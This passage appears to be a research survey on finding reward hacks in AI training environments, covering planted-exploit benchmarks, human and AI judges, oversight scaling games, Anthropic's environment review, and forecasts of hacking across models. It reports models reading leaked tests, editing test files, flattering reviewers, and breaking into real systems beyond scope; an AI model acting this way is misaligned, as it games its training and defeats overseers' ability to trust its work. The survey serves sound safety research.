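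In August 2026, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni released 89 command-line tasks with planted exploits (*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*). A script adds an "admin" folder to each task's environment. The folder contains the official solution, the tests that will grade the agent's work, and a note explaining the files, as if somebody had left them there by accident. Monitoring software records any access to the planted files, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether the agent cheated.

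With no warning in the prompt, five agents opened the planted files in 23% to 48% of tasks. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions lowered the rate for four of them but raised it for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 48% to 60%. These rates don't measure recall, because Roth and colleagues never asked the agents to look for exploits. To measure it, a developer would have to run the same tasks with instructions to find every exploit.

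Roth and colleagues describe their method as "sound but not complete". Every recorded hack is real, but an agent that uses a natural exploit without touching the folder counts as not having hacked. This could matter a good deal, because the audit behind *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* confirmed natural exploits in 47 of the 89 tasks in an earlier version of the benchmark. Roth and colleagues started from a newer version, in which 28 tasks had been revised.

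Planted exploits like these may be easier to find than natural ones. The folder has a suggestive name and is the same in every task, and opening a file takes one step. A natural exploit may require the tester to notice a weakness in the grader and then build something that uses it. A planted set also can't contain exploits that nobody has thought of.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, which introduced the method, found that hack rates fell as the planted exploit became harder to reach. The researchers hid the answer to a word game in a file at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location, and at the hardest, the file was encrypted and hidden among decoys. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 hacked every time at the easiest level and never at any other. A developer who planted only the easiest exploits would have concluded that these two models find every planted exploit.

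Results for one kind of exploit may not carry over to another, either. Roth and colleagues tested four of their models on a second benchmark, in which the tests contradict the task and an agent can pass only by cheating. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often in the tasks with planted files but least often on this benchmark.

The number of exploits planted in each environment can also distort the result. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a similar test with software flaws, one model found 91% of flaws when each file contained one but 39% when each contained nine. The models tended to stop after reporting a few. A recall rate measured with one planted exploit per environment may therefore overstate recall in environments with several.

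A developer can make the test more realistic by reusing natural exploits. The tasks in *Terminal Wrench* contain hundreds of them, and the developer's own records of past training runs may contain more. The developer could leave these exploits unrepaired in some environments, without telling the tester, and count how many the tester rediscovers. Exploits from past training runs are more useful because training has already led a policy to them. But a newer tester may have seen the published exploits in its training data, and both sources contain only exploits that somebody noticed.

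## What do people add to AI testers?

A tester has to find a behaviour that scores highly, and then somebody has to judge whether it is an exploit or a good answer. Drawing more samples, training attackers and using groups of attackers mostly help to find such behaviours. People can do both jobs, but they will probably fall behind at finding these behaviours long before they fall behind at judging them.

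People still have ideas that models lack, such as the human-devised exploits that mostly survived Zhong and colleagues' repairs. But a person might try only a few dozen attacks on a grading script in a day, while the policy in the *MiMo-V2.6* run made 25,088 attempts per training step. Human testers may also become less effective. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human attackers will succeed less often as models improve, although their forecast concerns attacks on models rather than on grading scripts.

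Judging is different because people decide what the true objective is. An agent that submits a lookup table instead of a compiler may be a far better programmer than its reviewer, but the reviewer can still say that nobody wanted a lookup table. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) argues that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI on questions of human preference.

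That argument covers only part of judging. Before reviewers can decide whether a behaviour is acceptable, they have to know what the agent did, and people have no special authority on what a program does. Reviewers would all object to the compiler being a lookup table, but only if they noticed that it was one. Hired reviewers may also misunderstand the objective, since they didn't set it.

### Teams of people and models

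OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early attempt to help people judge code they struggled to check alone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique other models' answers. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and kept a record of their changes. CriticGPT then reviewed the code, and so did other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review.

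CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ChatGPT without the special training. When contractors started from CriticGPT's review and edited it, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mostly by removing false reports.

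The critiques also helped people see problems they had overlooked. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem and a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand, the contractor agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated a "flawless" answer that poorly only 6% of the time. (The comparison flatters the critiques somewhat, because CriticGPT had picked out the suspicious answers first.)

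These were short pieces of code, unlike the long sessions of today's agents, and the contractors were not the best reviewers available. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, later tested a different way to divide work between people and AI. The task was to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Their AI rater researched each sentence with a search engine and rated it 50 times. Its confidence was the share of ratings that matched the most common one. People rated only the 280 of 1,918 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower.

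| Who rates | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, with people rating the uncertain ones | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The result in the last row depended on what people saw. When they saw the AI's reasoning along with its verdict, they accepted its mistakes. When they saw only search results and quotations, they did better where the AI's verdict was right and no worse where it was wrong. But by a later round, practice had made the raters more accurate, and the evidence no longer helped them. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than they were working alone.

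For reward testing, the weak point is the rule that sends cases to people. It relies on the AI having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, which was roughly true for ordinary sentences that nobody had optimized to fool it. Training a policy against an AI grader selects for answers that the grader scores highly, including some that it scores highly by mistake and with high confidence, which the rule would never send to a person. A developer who uses this arrangement should also send people some of the highest-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest.

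### Recognizing exploits

AI judges already recognize obvious exploits well. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking on short contest programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution as a hack on the unambiguous problems and missed no hack that the researchers knew of. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people labelled each of 200 samples of coding agents' work. AI judges agreed well with them on narrow checks, such as whether the agent had left its environment intact, but struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through long log files.

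Many of the remaining disagreements are about the definition of an exploit. For *HACKTRACE* (2026), a person labelled 305 coding attempts without seeing the AI judge's labels, and the two disagreed on nine. In two of these, the judge wrongly marked a program down for always printing the same output, even though that output was correct for every input. Two more were borderline. In the other five, the model had edited the test file, and the person didn't count the edit as a shortcut. To settle those five, somebody has to decide whether editing the tests is allowed, which even a smarter judge couldn't determine from the code.

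*BAITBENCH* (2026) ran into the same difficulty with machine-learning tasks. Its two AI judges agreed on 93.6% of runs overall, but on only 86.4% in one group of tasks, where they had different thresholds for dismissing an improvement as noise. The researchers also compared the judges with human labels on cases chosen to be difficult. When the two judges agreed, the human label matched theirs in 18 of 23 cases, so agreement between two models can't replace a human check on hard cases.

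People are less sure about these cases too. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers accepted about 81% of the generated examples they reviewed, and they rejected more when the type of hack was subjective. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compares AI judges with two human annotators. The judges agreed with an annotator in 163 of 180 comparisons on whether a text openly described a hack, but in only 48 of 60 on whether an answer was a hack.

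All of these studies use human labels as the standard. If an exploit fools both the person and the AI judge, the two agree, and that counts as a success. High agreement is therefore little evidence that the AI judge can catch exploits that people can't recognize, which are the ones a frontier policy is most likely to introduce.

Still, the disagreements suggest that setting rules is a good use of people's time. Once somebody has decided that agents may not edit test files, for example, an AI judge can apply that rule to thousands of rollouts. The person doesn't need to be a better programmer than the policy to make that decision.

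### When the judge is weaker than the policy

Scalable oversight is the study of how weaker overseers can supervise stronger AI systems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's chance of success depends on the difference in ability between it and the system it oversees. Language models played both the overseer, called the "Guard", and the "Houdini", which tried to get past the Guard without being caught or stopped.

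The researchers rated each model in each role with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, then

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins once in 11 games. These ratings apply to a single game. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then modelled how general ability g turns into skill at a game:

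E(g) = E₁ below g₁, then E₁ + α(g − g₁) up to g₂, then constant at E₂.

A model with general ability below g₁ can't really play, and one above g₂ gains no more skill. In between, each point of general ability adds α points of skill. This "double ReLU" curve fitted well when tested on a simple counting game. In the four oversight games, the relevant question is whether α is larger for Guards or for Houdinis.

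| Game | The Guard's job | Predicted success at a gap of 400 general points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who flips a coin is right 50% of the time, so 51.7% is close to useless.

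The predictions already assume the best available chain of overseers. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next, and every check has to succeed. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of game skill in both roles, and Guards and Houdinis of equal general ability are evenly matched. When a model checks one that is 400 points stronger, the check succeeds 9.1% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them creates two checks that each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed only 5.8% of the time. If the game instead gives Guards a 400-point advantage, a single check succeeds 50% of the time and the two-step chain 58%. A chain therefore helps when catching is easier than hiding, and otherwise the extra checks make failure more likely.

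Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to judging exploits. The Houdini had to write code that passed the original hidden tests, gave a wrong output on an input the Houdini chose, and didn't look suspicious to the Guard. Stronger Houdinis won more often only because more of their backdoors worked, and they were no better at hiding the ones that did. Even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards, so the predicted 10.0% seems to come from extending the fitted lines beyond the models Engels and colleagues tested.

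No people played as Guards, and nobody knows where a human reviewer would fall on these scales. The games also assume an opponent that wants to deceive. A policy that deletes a test file may make no effort to hide it, and a reviewer who can run the code and read the grader has more evidence than a Guard. The low success rates are probably too pessimistic for clumsy exploits, but they are a more serious warning about a policy that has learned what its reviewers like to see.

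### Checks that don't need a more capable judge

Reviewers who can't follow how an answer works can still run a perturbation check, which means changing something and scoring it again. For the compiler, the reviewer could replace the test programs with new ones of the same kind. A real compiler would still pass, while a lookup table would fail. For a written answer, the reviewer could remove the headings and disclaimers. If the score collapsed, that would suggest the grader had been rewarding them.

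The reviewer needs to know which changes should affect the score and which shouldn't. People can work this out from the true objective, which they know better than the code. But an exploit can keep scoring well after every harmless change. For example, a program that quits early with the status code for success will pass new tests as easily as old ones. To catch it, the reviewer has to make a harmful change, such as deleting the part that does the work, and see whether the score stays high when it should fall. A drop in score after a harmless change isn't proof of an exploit, because honest answers can also be fragile. And if the change accidentally makes the task harder or different, the scores can't be compared.

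Anthropic used a related method in September 2026 to study four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The case is only an analogy, because the researchers were judging a model's motives, not a reward. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic at first largely accepted that the model believed this. Its researchers then restarted the model from various points in the record and edited the clues it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof.

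So the stated belief probably didn't drive the model's actions, and the researchers didn't have to be cleverer than the model to establish this. Just reading the model's reasoning was less reliable. One of Anthropic's AI monitors would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

### Anthropic's review of its training environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes how AI and people divided the work of checking environments in frontier training. The company had started building tools to detect bad habits during reinforcement learning at the time of Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model whose tendency to hack rewards it noticed only late in training. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training. When the review flagged an environment,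 a person decided whether the problem was real.

In February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer, but the model had begun writing them on tasks that didn't. It had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version of the model from before it learned the behaviour, and changed the environments.

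The policy found these exploits before any tester did, but people recognized them soon afterwards, which limited the loss to a modest three days. The exploits were easy to see because the model addressed its reviewer by name. A policy that learned to please reviewers less conspicuously could have gone unnoticed for longer.

By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them, and a person still had to review each flag. Reward hacks and configuration errors built up because staff could not filter or fix them quickly enough. In its April risk update, Anthropic had reported that its check before training caught many problems but missed others, and that it had not measured how effective the check was.

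In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, partly because of reward hacking. It had also discovered that some runs were accidentally training on the model's private reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. It traced this to configuration errors in code that had grown messy over time. During the freeze, staff rebuilt the software and the review process, and rewards and environments now had to conform to an agreed specification. The people who had built each environment tested and repaired it, and every repaired environment needed a new certificate before returning to training.

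Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix during the freeze and reinstated them only after repairs. That figure counts broken tasks and configuration errors as well as exploitable rewards. These faults had built up even though the system already reviewed every environment automatically.

Human reviewers were a source of error as well as a bottleneck. They sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer than they should have been. The automated review missed other flawed environments altogether. Anthropic gives no numbers for either kind of failure. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and wants the environments' builders to help make the flags more precise.

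The September study of the four incidents describes a failure that careful adjudication would not have prevented. Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had conflicting signs about whether it was real and no solution within its permitted scope. The audits covered finished models rather than rewards, but Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to the incidents, partly because a model it deliberately trained on hackable environments behaved far worse in simulations.

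### What reviewers' time can cover

Competent reviewers can come to dismiss real flags when most flags are false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 environments contain an exploit. An automated review catches 18 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound environments, which adds 49 false alarms. Only about a quarter of the 67 flags are real, so reviewers learn to expect false alarms. If they dismiss a third of the real flags, eight exploitable environments stay in training instead of the two that the automated review missed.

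A developer could measure this by planting known exploits in the reviewers' queue, as it can for AI testers. It could also give reviewers a working demonstration of the exploit with each flag. A program that earns full marks for doing nothing is much harder to dismiss than a warning with a confidence score, and an AI attacker can produce such a demonstration with little extra work.

Time is the harder limit. CriticGPT's contractors took 50 minutes per review. At that rate, reading every rollout from one *MiMo-V2.6* training step would take about 20,900 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work. If AI judges sent people only the most suspicious 2%, the reviews would still take about 420 hours per step. When Anthropic searched for further incidents, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, narrowed them to 9.2 million and had Claude read those. A person who spent one minute on each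 would need about 77 working years.

Reviewing environments is far more manageable. At 50 minutes each, the 67 flags in the example would take about 56 hours to review, and each decision applies to every rollout in that environment. People's time is therefore most useful for decisions that cover many cases, such as whether agents may edit tests, which changes to an answer should affect its score, and whether a new kind of behaviour is clever or dishonest.

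People mainly add recognition, one of the advantages a tester can have over an equally capable policy, and specifically the judgment of what is acceptable. This makes the exploits that AI testers find more useful, but it does very little to help the testers find more of them. People's contribution also doesn't keep pace as a developer expands its training, because the number of new environments can double in a few months with AI help, while the number of people who understand what each one is supposed to reward grows slowly. Anthropic regained control by not changing its environments for a month, and a developer that can't hire reviewers fast enough can also limit how many environments it adds.

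## Can results from weaker models be extrapolated to the frontier?

A developer with no model stronger than its policy can train many weaker models on the same reward, measure how much each one hacks it, and extrapolate the trend to the policy. A series of models tested this way is a capability ladder, and each model is a rung.

To use a ladder, the developer chooses a measure of capability, such as parameter count, training compute or an exam score. It runs the same test on every model, fits a curve to the results and uses the curve to predict the result for the next rung. It can check the method by fitting the curve without the strongest model tested, then comparing the prediction for that model with its real result.

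In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested how well the benchmark scores of newer language models can be predicted from older ones. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date and fitted curves to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The best method used a model's release date to predict its general ability, and its general ability to predict its score. It was typically off by about 8 percentage points for the leading models of each period. A method that used training compute to predict chatbot ratings, and those ratings to predict the score, was off by about 20 points, so the choice of capability measure matters a great deal.

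A developer could use a ladder of weaker models to predict how often the policy will use a known exploit, when during training that exploit will become dominant, or whether the policy will find a new kind of exploit. Predicting the usage rate requires only one number per model, while predicting when the exploit will become dominant requires capturing how hacking spreads during training. The weaker models may provide no examples of a new kind of exploit.

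### How often models use a known exploit

Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen models of three sizes on the same leaky coding tests. The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters hacked the tests in 8%, 48% and 65% of rollouts. A developer who had results only for the two smaller models could draw a straight line through them, with size on a logarithmic scale, and would predict 66% for the largest, which is almost exactly right. A line through the logits of the hacking rates, which keeps predictions below 100%, gives 73%.

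The two lines diverge more for larger models. At 100 billion parameters, the first gives 117%, which is impossible, and the second gives 98%. Two points are also too few to show that either line is the right shape. A developer that had trained only the smallest model would have seen 8% and had little reason to expect 48% from the next larger one.

In some studies, measured hacking falls as models get larger or stronger. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models that read images hacked less often, though the largest, with 32 billion parameters, still hacked 11.9% of the time under the better of two rewards. Zhao and colleagues also found smaller gaps between visible and held-out test scores in stronger coding agents. Nearly all their agents did well on the visible tests, so the trend came from the weaker agents' low scores on the held-out ones. Some of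 those low scores may just reflect poor code, which would make hacking look more common among weaker agents than it is.

Zhao and colleagues tested finished models, whereas Beigi and colleagues trained each model on the flawed reward. A developer stress-testing a reward wants to know what training on that reward will do, so the second kind of comparison is more informative. Finished models differ in training, prompts and software as well as size. For this reason, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer a general effect of scale from these models' hacking rates.

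### Predicting when hacking takes over

In October 2026, Deng and colleagues released a simulator designed to predict when hacking will begin in a training run that hasn't happened yet. For each training problem, it stores the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a hack, or neither. It does not use the model's weights.

At each step, the simulator takes the problems scheduled for that step of the real run, draws the planned number of rollouts from the stored chances, and compares each rollout's reward with the average for the same problem. It then updates the chances by strengthening or weakening the changes that training has made so far, and by adding a new push towards correct answers or towards hacks. Rewarded rollouts on one problem also shift the chances on other problems, by amounts that the simulator estimates from real runs, so a hack can spread from the problem where it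 first succeeded. The size of each update depends on the planned learning rate, and part of each change carries over to the next step.

The main test used 992 programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The prompt told the model that a function called `run_tests()` would check its solution, but didn't show the function. A model could write its own version and earn full reward if its solution passed that version.

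Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten training runs of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Without fitting it to any training data from the 4-billion-parameter version, they then predicted onset in that model for eight recipes, each specifying the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per problem and the learning rate. Each recipe also had ten real runs, which they repeatedly split at random, using five as the correct result and the other five as a competing forecast.

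| | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset step | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across the eight recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Computing time for training runs | about 133 GPU-hours, once | about 245 GPU-hours per recipe |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the forecast ranked the recipes perfectly from earliest onset to latest. The simulator did better than real runs of the target model, even though it was fitted to a much smaller model. This is plausible because onset varies a lot between runs of the same recipe, so the median of five real runs is a noisy estimate, while the simulator can produce 100 runs with very little compute.

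One recipe, which had a lower learning rate, makes both methods look more accurate than they are. Both predicted its median onset with no error, probably because hacking never took over and the researchers count the last step as the onset when that happens. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs. The simulator was more accurate on six of the remaining seven recipes.

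The forecast also requires data from the larger model, because the small model's data only show the simulator how hacking spreads, not where it starts. Deng and colleagues therefore measured how often the larger model hacked on each problem before training, sampling 1,024 rollouts per problem. That is about a million rollouts, roughly 20 times as many as in their average training run. But rollouts without training take less compute, and a developer can always sample from the starting version of its frontier policy.

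This limits the method to exploits that the developer already knows about. If a hack never appears in the starting rollouts, the simulator gives it a small, arbitrary probability. The method also needs a detector that reliably separates hacks from honest solutions. Deng and colleagues' data covers two loopholes: the `run_tests()` loophole and a prompt that lets models earn reward by hard-coding the answers to visible examples. The figures in the table come only from the first. Both models belong to the same family, and the larger has less than seven times as many parameters as the smaller.

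Within those limits, the forecasts helped delay hacking. The researchers simulated various orders for the training problems and chose four in which they predicted hacking would take over late. In real training, this happened 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, and the models wrote slightly more correct code before that point. The loophole remained, so hacking could still have taken over in a longer run.

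### Predictions recorded before training

Lyu and colleagues used a much simpler method, making predictions only from a pattern's exposure, the expected number of times it appears and is rewarded per step. In their main runs, the number of steps before a pattern took hold was roughly 280 divided by its exposure. They then recorded predictions for ten more runs before training began.

In six of these runs, the fine-tuning data contained only two patterns, and exposure correctly identified the winning pattern in all six. In the other four, a rule rejected one of the patterns, as if a developer had patched it. Exposure identified the winner in three of those four runs, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in none.

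The failed prediction involved answers that pose as a system message. The judge accepted these 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary answers. The pattern therefore received barely more reward than average, and training hardly reinforced it. The policy instead learned a pattern that ranked third by exposure.

The predictions of timing were less precise. In one run, Lyu and colleagues predicted that the pattern would take hold at step 82, with a 90% window from step 44 to step 153, and it took hold at step 60. All nine correctly named patterns took hold within their windows, but the windows were wide. In all six two-pattern runs, exploitation came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

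Starting rates were a better guide here than in Deng and colleagues' experiments partly because Lyu and colleagues used the same base model, learning rate and number of rollouts throughout. When they changed the difficulty of the problems, their rule failed. On easy problems, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never took hold, although an exposure of 1.92 had been enough on hard ones. Changing the fine-tuning data made exploitation emerge about a third sooner than predicted.

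A simple formula can therefore work for one training recipe, but a developer that changes the recipe also needs to model the training process. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) makes the related argument that hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on badly specified rewards, based on experience training models in many domains.

All the policies in Lyu and colleagues' experiment had 1.5 billion parameters, so it doesn't compare models of different sizes. The experiment is still useful to a frontier developer, who can measure exposure by sampling the frontier policy itself instead of relying on a weaker model. But the policy may produce a pattern too rarely to measure. In the experiment, only 19 of 174,760 responses sampled from the policy before fine-tuning fell into any of the 14 patterns.

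### More attempts instead of more capability

Jones and colleagues developed a way to extrapolate from a small test to rare behaviour. For each query, they measured the probability that the model would show a given behaviour, which can be informative even if the behaviour never appears in the test. They then used the queries with the highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. They studied harmful answers and misaligned choices by finished models, so their results apply to tests of rewards only by analogy.

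The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Let p be the probability for a query, and define its score as

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Under fairly general conditions, the share of queries with scores above ψ falls in a regular way at the top of the range. If only one query in n has a score above ψ, then

ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where a and b are constants. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it to larger n.

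The same calculation could apply to training environments. Suppose a policy exploits the most vulnerable 1% of environments at least once per million rollouts, and the most vulnerable 0.1% at least once per 10,000. Between these two rates, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. On the fitted line, it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in n.

| Environments (n) | −ln p for the most vulnerable | Exploit rate |
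|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

A developer that tested 1,000 environments and saw no exploits could infer from this that a set of 100,000 probably contains some that the policy would exploit often.

The forecasts were useful but rough. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. When models had to choose between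 two actions, one of them misaligned, the forecast probability was off by only 0.05 on average.

All of these forecasts are for more queries of the same kind to the same model. The method doesn't predict what a more capable model will do, and Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the queries change. For a policy in training, a forecast applies only to the version the developer measured and becomes less reliable with each update.

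Measuring such small probabilities is also harder for exploits. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of a single sentence, which can be computed without generating any text. An exploit can take many forms over a long rollout, so the developer has to sample rollouts to estimate how likely it is. The research group EleutherAI tried to reduce the number of samples with importance sampling, which steers a model towards a rare behaviour and then corrects the result for how unlikely the steering was. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits, had the copy write reasoning, and made the original model continue from it. Early in training, the resulting estimates of the exploit rate were too low by orders of magnitude.

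### When models differ in more than capability

Extrapolating from weaker models to the frontier assumes that the models differ mainly in capability. Two models in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also differed in how readily they exploited coding problems without being told to. The researchers fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 20 billion both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. Qwen models also learned to hack very slowly in reinforcement learning.

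A developer that extrapolated from increasingly capable Qwen models would have badly underestimated hacking by GPT-OSS. The results also suggest that trends in which exploits models can find when told to hack may carry over between model families better than trends in what they do unprompted. Measuring what models can find is also more useful for a stress test, because training can make a rare exploit common.

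Model families don't always differ this much. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, Qwen, OLMo and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all ended up hacking in 45% to 50% of rollouts. Those models had trained at length on a reward with three fairly easy loopholes, which may have overcome any initial tendency not to hack.

The type of training can matter more than model size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on realistic multi-step tasks with shortcuts available. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%, although both have the same architecture and pretraining. V3 then learned mainly from example answers and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models' later training also differed in other ways. Even so, a curve based on size or pretraining compute would have predicted the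 same rate for both.

Thaman's results for Anthropic's models show how extrapolation can fail when models are ordered by release date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 3.9%. Extending that trend would have predicted an even higher rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Thaman recorded no shortcuts by that model. Developers change how they train their models in response to problems like reward hacking, and a curve fitted to earlier models doesn't account for such changes.

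### Tasks that get easier as models improve

A task's difficulty depends on the model attempting it, so a fixed set of tasks doesn't put the same pressure on every model. Gui found that searches for leaked answers were concentrated on the hardest problems, but measured difficulty by how much the reward varied between attempts, reasoning that a task with mixed results is at the edge of a model's ability. The two tasks on which no model looked for a leaked answer had some of the smallest variation. One was correcting an email address in a file header, and the other was adding a missing label to an image format. With so few tasks and no statistical test, the link between difficulty and searching for leaked answers is only suggestive.

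Thaman provides stronger evidence by testing 13 models on a standard and a hard version of each task, with the same shortcuts available in both. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the hard one. All 13 models had a higher hacking rate on the hard version. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard version but took them in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases, respectively, on the hard one.

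On a fixed set of tasks, hacking may decline as models improve because honest work becomes easier. This decline may not hold in frontier training, which moves on to harder tasks. A developer can reduce this problem by choosing tasks for each model so that all the models succeed at about the same rate, such as half the time. But stronger models then need harder tasks, which may have different exploits.

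### Thresholds and smoother measures

Even a series of similar, increasingly capable models can fail to predict frontier behaviour if reward hacking appears suddenly, as it did when Pan and colleagues increased the size of their networks. But some of these sudden changes may come from how researchers measure behaviour. If an exploit takes ten steps and the chance of getting each step right rises evenly from one model to the next, the chance of completing the whole exploit can stay near zero for several models and then rise sharply.

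| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the exploit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

A developer that counts only completed exploits sees almost none from the first two of five models, then a steep rise. If it measures success on the individual steps, the results for the same five models form a straight line. Jones and colleagues' method uses a similar idea, since the probability of a behaviour can rise smoothly long before the behaviour appears in a small test.

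An experiment by Beigi and colleagues offers some support for this reply. During training, they showed the model a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited test program would accept it, and how it could pass while failing the task. Their score was the share of solutions for which the model gave clear, specific answers to all three questions. In the main run, the score rose past 35% near step 124, about 40 steps before hacking became sustained. Some versions of the model that hacked in fewer than 5% of rollouts already had high scores, and 20 steps later they hacked in 37% of rollouts.

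This warning comes during a training run, but the same measure changed much less smoothly across model sizes. At the end of training, the score was 10% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 62% for 7 billion and 78% for 14 billion. Like the hacking rate, it jumped between 1.5 billion and 7 billion. Requiring good answers to all three questions may have contributed to the jump, as requiring ten successful steps does in the example. Separate scores for each question might form a smoother curve.

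Some thresholds also come from the task. Thaman linked tasks into chains and found that hacking rose sharply once a chain reached five steps. The fifth step was the first that an agent couldn't check for itself. A developer that had tested only shorter chains could not have discovered this rise through smoothing.

Smoother measures are therefore most useful when the developer knows which exploit to look for and can break it into steps. They help less if stronger models switch to an entirely different strategy, as the networks that learned to stop their cars on the slip road did, because weaker models may show no partial version of the new strategy to measure.

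### New kinds of exploit

All the ladders above count only exploits that somebody already knew how to detect. A new kind of exploit can make the measured hacking rate fall, because the detector records it as an honest success. The curve would then look most reassuring when it no longer measured hacking accurately. Thaman acknowledges that future models may use strategies that the benchmark's detection rules miss, and Lyu and colleagues say the same about their 14 patterns.

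EleutherAI's experiment is a limited test of how models cope with unfamiliar exploits, because the fine-tuning data included none of the 13 types tested. Fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when told to look. But Qwen 3 (32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 billion) showed some ability to replace a function with a fake one only after training on other exploits. A developer that tested only the original models would have missed this. The researchers already knew every exploit they were counting, because they had designed all 26 types themselves.

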